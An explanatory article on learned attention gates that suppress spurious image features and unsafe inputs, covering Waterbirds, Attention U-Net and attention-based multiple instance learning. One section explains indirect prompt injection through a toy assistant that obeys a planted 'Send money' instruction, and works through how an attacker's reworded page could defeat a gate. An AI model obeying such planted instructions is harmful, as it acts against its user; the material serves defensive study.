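# Learned attention gates for suppressing spurious or unsafe input features

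## Spurious features, unsafe inputs and the task of an attention gate

An attention gate is a small trained component inside a neural network that controls how much each part of an input can influence the output. It does this by scaling selected signals up or down, or shutting them off. Researchers build such gates to stop a model from relying on spurious features, which correlate with the right answer in the training data but do not determine it. They also build them to stop a model from acting on unsafe inputs, which would lead it to do harm, such as an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a web page. In both cases, developers usually have few labelled examples of the problem and want to leave the rest of the model unchanged.

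### A bird classifier that reads the background

Much of the work on misleading features uses one image dataset, Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird (seabirds and waterfowl) or a landbird (every other species). The backgrounds are either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, so a model that used only the background would be right 95% of the time.

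The bird is the core feature, a property of the input that determines the correct answer. The background is a spurious feature, which correlates with the correct answer in the training data but does not determine it. Chew and Wang (2026) point out in *Deep Attention Reweighting* that core features remain useful when conditions change because they are causally tied to the label. A model that relies on the background fails on a duck in a forest. Surner, Khelil and Bothmann (2025), in *Invariance Pair Guidance*, mention diagnostic models that relied on hospital-specific tags on radiographs instead of signs of disease. In a standard test of whether two sentences contradict each other, words such as "never" appear so often in the contradictory pairs that a model can use them as a shortcut.

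To find such failures, researchers divide the data into groups. A group contains all examples that share a class and a value of the spurious feature, so Waterbirds has four: waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on land and landbirds on water. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of P(prediction = correct class | g)

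Average accuracy can hide a very poor result on a small group. Of the 4,795 training images only 56 show waterbirds on land, which is about 1.2%. If the test data had the same mix, a model could get every one of those birds wrong and lose little more than one percentage point of average accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, in the usual way, by minimising its average error. It reached 97.3% average accuracy on the test images and 60.0% on the worst group. (Their test set has as many landbirds on water as on land, and likewise for waterbirds, so that the rare groups are large enough to measure. They then weighted the average back to the training proportions.)

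That 60.0% is a 2019 baseline that other methods have since far exceeded. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports 91.4% for group DRO, which trains on the loss of the worst-performing group, and 86.7% for Just Train Twice, which trains a second model with extra weight on the images the first model got wrong. Neither method uses an attention gate, so a gate must be compared with results like these as well as with ordinary training.

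Waterbirds also has weaknesses as a benchmark. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that most methods lose a good deal of worst-group accuracy when the mix of species within the smallest group changes moderately. It also reports results on a version of the dataset with corrected labels. A high score on the original images may therefore depend partly on which birds they show.

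### An assistant that meets a planted instruction

The second example comes from language models. A user asks an assistant to count the letter R in some text from the web, and the text includes the words "Send money". If the assistant has a payment tool and obeys the text, the user loses money. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) use this pair of instructions to illustrate their defence in *Heads of Security*.

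A prompt injection is an instruction placed in a language model's input that the model then follows as if its user had given it. The attacker can type the instruction into the application (direct injection) or deliver it through outside content such as a web page, an email or a document (indirect injection). *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) gave an early account of indirect injection and demonstrated it against real systems, including Bing Chat. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 injections, and a measurement by Google that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

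The weakness arises because the user's request and the web page reach the language model as one sequence, and nothing in the basic design marks one part as an instruction and the other as material to read. For this reason, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a system that an outsider can induce to use its powers on the outsider's behalf.

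A planted instruction is an unsafe input feature, meaning a part or property of the input that causes harm if the model acts on it. Unlike a spurious background, such as the forest behind a duck, it is written by an attacker, who can reword it after seeing a defence fail or succeed. The assistant also has to read the web page to count the letters, so a gate that blocked the whole page would make the assistant useless for the task. However, the application normally knows which text came from the user and which from outside, whereas the pixels of a bird photograph carry no such labels. The gate of Shilov and colleagues receives the boundary between trusted and untrusted text from the application, so it doesn't need to work out which words are suspicious.

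People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, as Willison (2024) complained. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model produce something its safety training should have led it to refuse. The attacker in a jailbreak is typically the user, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes, whereas in an indirect injection the user is often the victim.

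Damianakis and Psounis distinguish jailbreaks from injections more exactly. They define a jailbreak by its goal and target, defeating the model's own safety training, and an injection by its method, overriding the instructions of an application or a user. An attack can be one without the other. Text that makes a translation tool write harmless computer code is an injection but not a jailbreak, because it doesn't have to defeat any safety training. A role-play trick sent to a model with no application instructions to override is only a jailbreak. The two can also combine. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) observes that an injection that takes over an assistant may then cause unsafe use of its tools.

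In a typical jailbreak, all of the text comes from the user, so there is no boundary between trusted and untrusted text, and the gate must act on some other signal inside the model.

### Attention as a weighted sum

Most of these gates modify the attention operation. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) describe what its many variants have in common. The model calculates a nonnegative attention weight for each part of the input, with the weights adding up to 1. It then multiplies each part's internal representation by its weight and adds up the results.

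A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one internally as a list of numbers, a vector. From these vectors it computes three further kinds of vector. The position that is gathering information has a query. Every token has a key, which the model compares with the query to set that token's weight, and a value, which holds the content that gets passed on. If the query is q, the key of token j is k_j and each has d numbers, then the score of token j is

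s_j = (q · k_j) / √d

where q · k_j means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

a_j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_n))

This example uses three tokens and invented numbers. The tokens are "count" from the user, "send" from the web page, and "answer", the position from which the model begins its reply. The query at "answer" is (1, 1, 1, 1), so d is 4 and √d is 2. In a real model the values are vectors too, but here each value is a single number, positive if it favours a payment and negative if it favours a count of the letters.

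| Token | Key | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| count | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | −1 | −0.67 |
| send | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | +4 | +0.98 |
| answer | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.00 |

The sum of the last column is +0.31. It is positive, so this toy assistant sends the money.

Each layer of a transformer, the design behind current language models, has many attention heads that work in parallel, and each head computes its own attention weights. Llama-3.3-70B, one of the models that Shilov and colleagues defend, has 80 layers of 64 heads, or 5,120 in total. Heads specialise to some degree, which is why a gate may treat them differently.

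Image networks can apply the same arithmetic to locations in the picture instead of tokens. Many finish by averaging all locations equally, so the forest counts as much as the duck. Chew and Wang replace this average with learned weights. A gate may change the weights on tokens or locations, or scale the output of a whole head. It may compute its settings for each input or keep them fixed.

### Why labels are scarce

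A gate has to learn what to let through, and the examples it would need are hard to get for three separate reasons.

One problem is a shortage of examples in which the spurious feature and the class disagree. Waterbirds has 56 waterbirds on land, and other datasets may have no such examples. Even where they exist, someone has to identify them. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier for toxic online comments, which may learn to associate mentions of certain religions or races with toxicity. To assign every training comment to its group, annotators would have to record every demographic identity it mentions.

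Researchers try to reduce the extra labels and data needed to deal with spurious features. Liu and colleagues use group labels only on a small validation set, to choose training settings. Chew and Wang train on a small, balanced labelled dataset in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the class. Surner and colleagues use pairs of examples that differ only in the spurious feature, such as the same digit in two colours, and often need pairs amounting to less than 3% of the training data.

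Training data can also lack information about where the relevant evidence lies. A label such as "waterbird" doesn't show which pixels justify it, so some methods need a person to draw a box around the bird. Sagawa and colleagues started from photographs that came with exact outlines of every bird, but few datasets include these. Some features have no clear location, and Surner and colleagues argue that a pair of contrasting examples can convey such features when a box can't.

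Defences against unsafe inputs have few attacks to train on, and the lack of variety is a bigger obstacle than the small number. In *AttentionSwitch*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) train a defence against jailbreaks on as few as 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts, then test it on 2,115 new harmful prompts of nine attack types, six of which were absent from training. Developers can produce injections in bulk by inserting stray instructions into ordinary text, as Shilov and colleagues do for their training data, but those examples share a form, and attackers can invent new ones.

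### Weight, effect and explanation

It is easy to confuse three questions about a gate: whether it reduces the unwanted feature's effect on the model's output, how anyone could tell whether it does, and whether its weights show what the model relied on.

A gate should reduce the causal effect of the feature it suppresses. If it has dealt with the background, replacing a forest with a lake should leave the prediction almost unchanged. The usual scores measure this only partly. Worst-group accuracy may rise because the network has become better at recognising birds, even if it still gives some weight to the water. The attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that succeed, may fall because the test attacks were weak. A more direct check is to change the feature and record how much the output changes, as Chew and Wang do by replacing one part of an image with the same part from another.

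An attention gate could protect a model well even if its weights were a poor guide to the model's reasons. Serrano and Smith require an explanation to report the true reasons for an output, even when the output is wrong. By that standard, a faithful explanation of a bird classifier that wrongly relies on water would identify the water as a reason for its output.

The toy assistant shows that a token's weight may not match its effect on the output. In the table, "count" has by far the largest weight. Serrano and Smith test a token's importance by setting its weight to zero, rescaling the other weights to add up to 1 again, and rerunning the rest of the model. When "count" is removed this way, the output is +2.92 and the assistant still sends the money. Removing "send", which has barely a third of the weight of "count", changes the output to −0.88, and the assistant counts the letters instead.

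If a gate multiplies the web page's share by 0.1 before the weights are rescaled, the weight on "send" drops from 0.245 to 0.031 and the output becomes −0.73, so the gate has worked. But suppose the attacker then rewords the page so that its key stays the same and its value rises from 4 to 40, an exaggerated figure. The weights on "send" and "count" remain 0.031 and 0.853, yet the output rises to +0.40 and the money is sent. Checking the weights alone would not distinguish the unsafe case from the safe one.

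Serrano and Smith concluded from experiments on real text classifiers that attention "noisily predicts" how much a part of the input matters but is not a fail-safe indicator of it. Below, "suppression" therefore means a reduction in a feature's causal effect on the model's output. A lower attention weight on the feature may or may not come with suppression.

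## How a gate computes its weights and where it is placed

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Attention Mechanisms in Computer Vision*, put almost all the attention methods used on images into one form:

output = f(g(x), x)

Here x is the input, g computes the weights and f applies them. The choice of g determines whether a gate can close completely, and what it can block depends on where f acts.

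### Three ways to turn scores into weights

Suppose an image network gives every location in a picture a score s_i, which is high if the location looks relevant. A sigmoid gate converts each score separately into a weight between 0 and 1, and the network multiplies the features at that location by it:

α_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−s_i))

Softmax, which the toy assistant above used on tokens, divides a fixed total of 1 among the locations.

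A hard mask keeps a location or removes it:

m_i = 1 if s_i > 0, otherwise 0

The table applies all three to two pictures, each with three locations, using invented scores. The first picture contains a duck. In the second, shallow water replaces the duck, and the other two locations keep their scores.

| Picture | Location | Score | Sigmoid | Softmax | Hard mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With duck | Duck | 2 | 0.881 | 0.946 | 1 |
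| With duck | Reeds | −1 | 0.269 | 0.047 | 0 |
| With duck | Open water | −3 | 0.047 | 0.006 | 0 |
| Without duck | Shallow water | −2 | 0.119 | 0.245 | 0 |
| Without duck | Reeds | −1 | 0.269 | 0.665 | 0 |
| Without duck | Open water | −3 | 0.047 | 0.090 | 0 |

While the duck is there, softmax holds the reeds down more firmly than the sigmoid does. Once it has gone, the softmax weight on the reeds jumps from 0.047 to 0.665, although their score is the same as before. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so it cannot give every location a low weight. A classifier behind it would receive a full-strength average of the background. (Language models have a partial way round this. Shilov and colleagues note that the token marking the start of the text usually acts as an "attention sink", a place for weight that no other token needs.)

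The sigmoid gives the reeds a weight of 0.269 in both pictures, and it could bring all three weights close to zero if the scores were low enough. The weights never reach zero, so a strong enough feature still gets through, and only the hard mask can block a feature completely.

A hard mask is difficult to train. A small change in a score usually leaves the mask unchanged, which provides no signal for which way to adjust the score in ordinary training, which works by small adjustments. The earliest attention networks for images picked out one region after another and had to be trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). Sigmoid and softmax gates change smoothly, so they can be trained together with the rest of the network.

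### The additive gate of Attention U-Net

In *Attention U-Net*, Oktay, Schlemper and colleagues (2018) designed a gate for medical scans that computes its scores from the detail at a location and the wider context around it.

Oktay and colleagues started with U-Net, a network for segmentation, which means labelling every point of a scan as belonging to an organ or not. The first half of a U-Net shrinks the scan step by step into coarser feature maps, which show roughly where things are but lose fine detail. The second half enlarges them again. Skip connections carry detailed maps from the first half directly to the second, but these maps include irrelevant background as well as the organ. Oktay and colleagues put their gates on these connections.

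At each location i, the gate works as follows:

1. It takes x_i, the vector of values that the detailed feature map holds at that location, and g_i, a vector from a coarser map that covers a wider area. Oktay and colleagues call g the gating signal.
2. Two learned matrices, W_x and W_g, convert these vectors to the same length.
3. The gate adds the results together with a learned constant b, and sets any negative number in the sum to zero. This last operation is the nonlinearity known as ReLU.
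4. A learned vector ψ and a second constant c reduce what remains to a single score: s_i = ψ · ReLU(W_x x_i + W_g g_i + b) + c.
5. The sigmoid turns the score into a weight α_i.
6. The network multiplies x_i by α_i and passes the product on.

The gate computes its weights on the coarser grid and interpolates them to fit the detailed one.

An example with single numbers instead of vectors shows what the context adds. Let x be 1 where the tissue looks like pancreas and −1 where it doesn't, and let g be 1 in the part of the abdomen where the pancreas lies and −1 elsewhere. Let W_x and W_g be 1, b be 0, ψ be 3 and c be −3. Pancreas-like tissue in the right place gives ReLU(2) = 2, a score of 3 and a weight of 0.953. If the tissue, the place or both are wrong, the ReLU gives 0, so the score is −3 and the weight is 0.047.

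Adding the two signals takes more computation than multiplying them, but Oktay and colleagues chose addition because it had been more accurate in earlier experiments. They chose the sigmoid because repeated softmax left too few active locations and the gates trained better with the sigmoid.

*Attention Gated Networks* (Schlemper, Oktay and colleagues, 2019) extended the design to classifying whole images, where the researchers again found softmax too sparse. They instead subtracted the lowest value on the map from every value and divided by the sum of the results. Applied to the scores of the empty lake, this would give the shallow water 0.33, the reeds 0.67 and the open water exactly 0. The weights still add up to a fixed total, so the problem with irrelevant pictures remains.

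### Why a closed gate also slows learning

Training adjusts each parameter of a network according to its gradient, the amount by which the error would change if the parameter changed slightly. If Φ stands for the parameters of the layer that produced x_i, the product rule gives

∂(α_i x_i)/∂Φ = α_i · ∂x_i/∂Φ + (∂α_i/∂Φ) · x_i

The first term contains α_i, so at a weight of 0.047 the location's effect on the earlier layer through this term is less than 5% of what it would be without a gate. The second term comes from the gate's calculation and contains the slope of the sigmoid, α_i(1 − α_i). That slope falls from 0.25 for a half-open gate to about 0.045 at a weight of 0.047, so this term shrinks as well.

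Oktay and colleagues present the weak gradient through closed gates as a benefit, because the earlier layers then learn mostly from the regions that matter for the task. This works only if the gate suppresses the right regions. If it closes early on real evidence, the weak gradient makes it slow to reopen. In both papers, training therefore starts with the gates open everywhere, but Schlemper and colleagues still found it difficult because of vanishing gradients.

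The gate's formula does not distinguish spurious features from core ones. On the Waterbirds dataset, letting water features through the gate lowers the training error. Which features the gate learns to suppress depends on its training examples and labels.

### Results on scans and ultrasound

Oktay and colleagues tested their gates on two sets of abdominal CT scans. CT-150 has 150 scans of patients with stomach cancer. Three researchers outlined the pancreas, liver and spleen in these scans with software help, and a clinician checked the outlines. CT-82 is a public set of 82 scans with the pancreas outlined by hand. The pancreas is the hardest of the three organs to outline because it varies in shape and differs little in brightness from its surroundings.

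Schlemper and colleagues added a fetal ultrasound dataset of 2,694 examinations done at 18 to 22 weeks of pregnancy. The network had to recognise which of 13 standard views a frame showed, or label it as background. They trained it on 122,233 frames and tested it on 38,243 from other women.

The table compares networks with and without gates. For CT, the overall score is the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined size. For ultrasound, it is F1, the same formula applied to counts of frames. Precision is the share of the network's positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases it finds.

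| Test | Overall score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT-150 pancreas, 120 training scans | 0.814 → 0.840 | 0.848 → 0.849 | 0.806 → 0.841 |
| CT-150 pancreas, 30 training scans | 0.741 → 0.767 | 0.789 → 0.794 | 0.743 → 0.762 |
| CT-82, trained only on CT-150 | 0.690 → 0.712 | 0.680 → 0.693 | 0.733 → 0.751 |
| CT-82, after further training on it | 0.820 → 0.831 | 0.824 → 0.825 | 0.828 → 0.840 |
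| CT-82, trained on it from scratch | 0.815 → 0.821 | 0.815 → 0.815 | 0.826 → 0.835 |
| Ultrasound, smallest network | 0.899 → 0.922 | 0.878 → 0.916 | 0.922 → 0.929 |
| Ultrasound, medium network | 0.923 → 0.929 | 0.916 → 0.924 | 0.931 → 0.934 |
| Ultrasound, largest network | 0.931 → 0.933 | 0.924 → 0.931 | 0.938 → 0.935 |

The gates raised the CT network from 5.88 to 6.40 million parameters, so Oktay and colleagues checked whether size alone explained the gain. An ungated U-Net with 10.40 million parameters scored 0.825 on the first test, compared with 0.840 for the smaller gated network. With 120 training scans, the gates made almost no difference on the spleen and kidneys, which are easier to see. On ultrasound, the gates' advantage nearly disappeared as the networks grew.

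Gains of two or three points were also hard to trust in this field at the time. *nnU-Net* (2018) left attention mechanisms out of its design and suggested that some recent changes to U-Net were partly overfitted to particular problems, or had looked good in comparison with poor reimplementations of competing methods. Franco-Barranco, Muñoz-Barrutia and Arganda-Carreras (2021), in *Stable deep neural network architectures for mitochondria segmentation on electron microscopy volumes*, rebuilt the leading methods for one microscopy dataset from their published descriptions. None of the rebuilt methods reached its published score at first, and only some occasionally did after extensive tuning.

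### Did the gates suppress the background?

Besides better scores, both papers claim that networks with these gates "implicitly learn to suppress irrelevant regions". *From Convolution to Transformer*, a 2026 comparison of U-Net designs, still describes the gates as a way to highlight tumours and suppress normal brain tissue.

The word "implicitly" needs qualifying for the CT scans, because the training labels marked every point as organ or background and so gave the network the exact location of the irrelevant regions. Labels of this kind reduce reliance on spurious features even without a gate. *Reducing Reliance on Spurious Features in Medical Image Classification with Spatial Specificity* (Saab, Hooper and colleagues, 2022) compared models trained on three kinds of label to find collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Models trained with only yes-or-no labels had a robust AUROC of 0.46, compared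 with 0.72 for boxes around the abnormality and 0.82 for full outlines. Robust AUROC is a ranking score on which guessing gets about 0.5. The gated and ungated U-Nets were trained on the same outlines, so the labels don't explain the difference between them, but the labels may well explain much of the attention to the right organ.

The CT gains don't fit the claim very well either. A network that had stopped responding to misleading background should mark fewer wrong points as pancreas, which would raise its precision. But precision hardly changed in four of the five CT tests. Nearly all the improvement was in recall, meaning the gated network found more of the pancreas.

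The ultrasound results are better evidence. The labels named only the view, with no outlines, and the smallest network's precision rose by nearly four points. Schlemper and colleagues attribute this to the suppression of background noise, but they didn't test that by altering the background. They compared boxes derived from the attention maps with boxes drawn around the anatomy. The overlap (shared area divided by combined area) averaged 0.73 for kidneys but only 0.31 for the facial profile and the femur. They acknowledge that the map "does not necessarily agree with the object of interest".

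None of these tests broke a known spurious correlation. The closest was testing networks trained on CT-150 on CT-82 without further training, which changed the patients and the scans. The Dice score fell by 0.124 for the ungated network and 0.128 for the gated one, so the gates gave no added protection. The ultrasound data had an obvious spurious feature, the on-screen text and marks around the picture. Schlemper and colleagues cropped the frames to stop the network from learning these, in effect applying a hard mask to the input, so they did not test whether the gate could have suppressed the marks.

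In *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024), Lin, Weng and colleagues trained a segmentation network other than Attention U-Net on 3,775 fetal ultrasound images that still had text and measuring marks on them. When they digitally removed the marks from the test images, the Dice score (out of 100) fell from 77.0 to 70.9 on the head and from 76.3 to 71.8 on the cervix. They also trained an ordinary U-Net on photographs of skin lesions, most of which were near the centre of the picture, and it missed lesions near the edge. Training on outlines therefore doesn't guarantee that a segmentation network ignores spurious features, and it is unknown whether Attention U-Net's gates would have helped.

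In both Attention U-Net and the ultrasound classifier, background information can reach the output without passing through a gate, which is a further reason for doubt. Attention U-Net has no gate on its first skip connection, which carries the finest detail. The ultrasound classifier combines its gated features with a plain average over the coarsest feature map.

### Where a gate can sit

A mask applied to the input blanks out pixels before the network sees them, which removes their content completely if the mask covers the right pixels. Such a mask cannot remove a feature that has no specific location, such as the overall look of images from one hospital's scanner, or one that lies on the object itself. The blank area can also cause errors. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) examines "missingness bias", the shift in predictions caused by masking, and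 finds that the mask's shape may contribute to it.

A gate on a feature map acts on values that the network has already computed, and each value may contain information from neighbouring locations. *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2023) compared hard masks at different depths of a convolutional network, ConvNeXt-B. The networks learned to name 200 bird species from ordinary photographs and were then tested on Waterbirds, which contains the same species. A separate network supplied the outline of the bird for the mask. Accuracy was 76.2% with no mask, 78.4% with the mask after the last stage, 80.0% with it after the stage before that, and 87.0% with it on the image itself. By the late stages, some of the background had evidently spread into the locations that the mask left open. The soft gates of Attention U-Net also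 act on feature maps and face the same problem.

A feature-map gate can instead scale a whole map, which represents one learned pattern, at every location. Squeeze-and-excitation, a design that Guo and colleagues describe, averages each map over the picture and computes one sigmoid weight per map from the averages. It could weaken a map that responds to ripples on water, wherever they appear. If the same map also helps the network recognise feathers, the gate would weaken that signal too.

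In a language model, a gate can be placed on the links between tokens, where it changes how much one token draws on another. Shilov and colleagues add the logarithm of a sigmoid weight to the score before softmax, which multiplies the token's share by that weight before the shares are rescaled, as with the factor of 0.1 in the toy assistant. Adding minus infinity instead blocks the link completely, which is called a hard mask. Such a gate can block a web page for one attention head and leave it available to another. But softmax cancels out a gate value that is the same for every token, so the gate can only move weight from some tokens to others. It also doesn't change the content that gets through.

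**On the output of a head.** A gate can also scale an attention head's entire output. Obidov and colleagues multiply this output by one positive number at each position in the prompt. This can make a head that contributes to harmful answers much weaker, or strengthen one that helps the model refuse. It cannot remove a single token's contribution, because the head has already mixed the tokens together and the gate scales the harmful and harmless parts by the same proportion.

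## How a gate learns from few labels

A label such as "waterbird" applies to a whole picture, so an attention gate has to use the error in the final prediction to learn which locations to favour. A short derivation gives the learning rule, which we can use to work out which examples close a gate and roughly how many are needed.

### The training signal for one location

Let v_i be the content vector at location i, s_i its score and a_i its softmax weight. The network pools the content into

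z = a_1 v_1 + … + a_n v_n

and a classifier turns z into a prediction with loss L. Raising s_i increases the weight a_i and takes the same amount from the other weights, because softmax weights add up to 1:

∂a_i/∂s_i = a_i(1 − a_i), and ∂a_j/∂s_i = −a_i a_j for every other location j

Multiplying each change by the content at its location and adding up gives ∂z/∂s_i = a_i(v_i − z). By the chain rule,

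∂L/∂s_i = a_i · (∂L/∂z) · (v_i − z)

The difference v_i − z is the direction in which the pooled output moves if location i gets more weight. Training raises the location's score if that move would lower the loss, and lowers the score if it would raise the loss. The formula doesn't include whether the location is relevant, so training lowers a spurious location's score only when its content makes the prediction worse than the current mixture does.

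Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, find that the early updates of a simplified attention layer subtract the average in the same way. In their set-up, the classifier's weights all start at zero, so ∂L/∂z is zero and the first training step leaves the attention unchanged. The attention starts to learn at the second step, once the classifier has picked up part of the signal. A gate trained together with a classifier therefore depends on what the classifier learns first.

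A gate trained on few labels may well learn the spurious feature. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) proves that this happens in a two-layer image network without attention, under a simplified model of the data. It shows that the network learns the spurious feature quickly while its response to the core feature hardly changes, which leaves worst-group accuracy at zero.

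### One disagreeing image against twelve

In this example with invented numbers, a picture has two locations, a bird and its background, and both start with a weight of 0.5. The content of each location is a single number, positive if it supports the correct class. The bird contributes +1, and the background contributes +3 when it agrees with the class and −3 when it disagrees. Training changes only the scores, not these values. The loss is logistic, L = log(1 + exp(−z)), and its gradient with respect to z is −1/(1 + exp(z)).

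| | Background agrees | Background disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled output z | 2 | −1 |
| ∂L/∂z | −0.119 | −0.731 |
| Background's content minus z | +1 | −2 |
| Gradient for the background's score | −0.060 | +0.731 |
| Change in the score (step size 1) | +0.06 | −0.73 |

One disagreeing image offsets about twelve agreeing ones because the model gets it wrong, so the loss is about six times as steep there, and the background is also twice as far from the mixture.

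If the background agrees with the label in 95% of the images, as in Waterbirds, there are 19 agreeing images for each disagreeing one. Together, these 20 images change the background's score by 19 × 0.060 − 0.731 = +0.40, so the first step opens the gate to the background. On a balanced set, each pair of one agreeing and one disagreeing image changes the score by −0.67, so the gate begins to close. If no image disagrees, every image raises the score and nothing closes the gate.

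The next table shows the result of continuing the training until the two kinds of push cancel out, assuming the gate gives every background the same score.

| Share of images that agree | Average change in the first step | Final weight on the background | Prediction on disagreeing images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +0.060 | approaches 1 | wrong |
| 95% | +0.020 | 0.67 | wrong |
| 90% | −0.019 | 0.40 | wrong |
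| 80% | −0.099 | 0.17 | right |
| 50% | −0.336 | approaches 0 | right |

At 90%, the first step starts to close the gate, but the gate stops closing too early. As the weight on the background falls, the disagreeing images produce smaller errors and so change the gate less. A somewhat less skewed training set may therefore not be enough.

*Decompose-and-Compose* (2024) describes the same weakness in real training. In images from the larger groups, both the bird and the background fit the label, so a model that attends to the background still gets a low loss. Images from the smaller groups appeared more often among those with high losses.

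A developer who knows in which images the spurious attribute and the class disagree can build a balanced set, and finding those images may take few labels. *Spread Spurious Attribute* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022) trains one model to guess the spurious attribute from a small labelled sample, then uses its guesses to train a second model with group DRO. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour is the class and gender the spurious attribute, labelling 993 of the 182,637 examples gave a worst-group accuracy similar to labelling all of them. On the sentence-pair task with the misleading negation words, 4,123 of 288,637 were enough.

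The first model becomes confident about the larger groups sooner, so it would label too many examples as belonging to them. To make all groups contribute equally to its training, Nam and colleagues set a separate confidence threshold for each group. They didn't train a gate, but the model's guesses could in principle be used to choose a balanced set of images to train one.

### One label for a whole collection of parts

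In multiple instance learning, one label covers a whole collection of parts. Researchers call the collection a bag and the parts instances. A bag is positive if at least one of its instances is:

Y = max(y_1, …, y_K)

The instance labels y_k exist in principle, but the training data don't include them. In pathology, for example, a pathologist records whether a tissue image contains cancer rather than marking every cancerous cell, which would take far longer.

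Networks for this task usually combined the instances by averaging them or taking the maximum. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, replaced these fixed rules with learned attention weights. If h_k is the vector for instance k, their first version computes the score w · tanh(V h_k), where w and V are learned and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. For small inputs tanh is nearly a straight line, and they were concerned that this would limit the relations the layer could learn. Their gated version adds a sigmoid factor with its own learned matrix U:

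s_k = w · (tanh(V h_k) ⊙ sigmoid(U h_k))

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors number by number. Softmax then turns the scores into weights.

Suppose V h, U h and w are single numbers instead of vectors. V h is 2 for a dark cell nucleus, U h is 2 for a large nucleus and −2 for a small one, and w is 4. A large dark nucleus then gets a score of 4 × 0.964 × 0.881 = 3.40, and a small dark one gets 4 × 0.964 × 0.119 = 0.46. After softmax, the large nucleus has about 19 times the weight of the small one. The tanh part alone would give both the same weight, because in this example it depends only on darkness.

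The sigmoid in this design acts inside the score, whereas in Attention U-Net it multiplies the content directly. The final weights add up to 1 even when a bag contains nothing relevant.

The layer remains in use. *A deep multiple instance learning approach based on coarse labels* (2025) applies it to land-cover maps, with a separate attention layer for each class. It also proposes a version that replaces tanh and sigmoid with a different function, because both flatten out at large inputs.

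Ilse and colleagues' method did about as well as the best earlier methods on five standard datasets for this task. They also tested it on bags of handwritten digits, where a bag was positive if it contained a 9. With about ten digits per bag and only 50 to 150 training bags, attention ranked the test bags significantly better than any alternative. With enough training data, all the methods performed about equally well.

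The next experiments used two sets of stained tissue images. The breast set has 58 images, each cut into 672 patches and labeled by whether the whole image shows cancer. The colon set has 100 images, cut into patches around cell nuclei. A colon image is positive if it contains at least one nucleus from an epithelial cell, the type of cell in which colon cancer starts.

| How the network combines patches | Breast accuracy | Breast recall | Colon accuracy | Colon recall |
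|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.607 | 0.546 | 0.824 | 0.753 |
| Average | 0.741 | 0.654 | 0.860 | 0.804 |
| Attention | 0.745 | 0.715 | 0.904 | 0.855 |
| Gated attention | 0.755 | 0.731 | 0.898 | 0.851 |

Attention was clearly more accurate than plain averaging on the colon images. On the breast images, its lead of 1.4 points was smaller than the standard error of either result, so the 58 images were too few to show a gain. The sigmoid factor made little difference on either set.

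The colon images came with labels for individual nuclei, which the network did not use in training. Ilse and colleagues displayed the attention weights as a heat map, compared it by eye with the epithelial nuclei in example images, and found a "substantial matching".

### What a bag label leaves open

Suppose every cancer slide in a training set came from a hospital that marks its slides with blue ink, and no healthy slide has ink. The rule "at least one patch shows ink" then fits the labels as well as "at least one patch shows a tumour". The gradient raises the score of whichever patches the classifier already responds to. More slides of the same kind would not change this.

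Healthy slides with ink on them would help, because every instance in a negative bag is negative, including any that contain ink. These slides serve the same purpose as the disagreeing images in the bird example. Marking the tumour on a few slides would also directly identify the regions the gate should weight most, but it takes an expert's time.

A positive label also doesn't specify how many instances are positive. Once a few tumour patches are enough for a correct prediction, the loss is small and training does little to raise the scores of the others, so a heat map may show only part of a tumour. Ilse and colleagues cite earlier studies in which methods that classify each instance did so with low accuracy, and different methods disagreed about individual instances.

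### Web searches and scribbles as labels

Bags can also make up for wrong labels. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Attend in groups*, trained a network to recognise 431 car models from 213,072 images that they had collected by searching the web for each model's name. In a sample they checked, about 30% of the images were outliers. They combined several images with the same label into one training example and counted the label as correct if at least one image showed the right car. If a share ξ of the images is mislabelled, and the errors are independent, a group of K images has a correct label with probability

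p = 1 − ξ^K

When 30% of labels are wrong, a single image has a correct label 70% of the time, and a pair includes at least one correctly labelled image 91% of the time. The attention gate then has to find the useful regions among the images in the group. On a clean test set, plain averaging reached 66.86% accuracy, attention alone reached 73.64%, and attention with pairs of images reached 76.58%.

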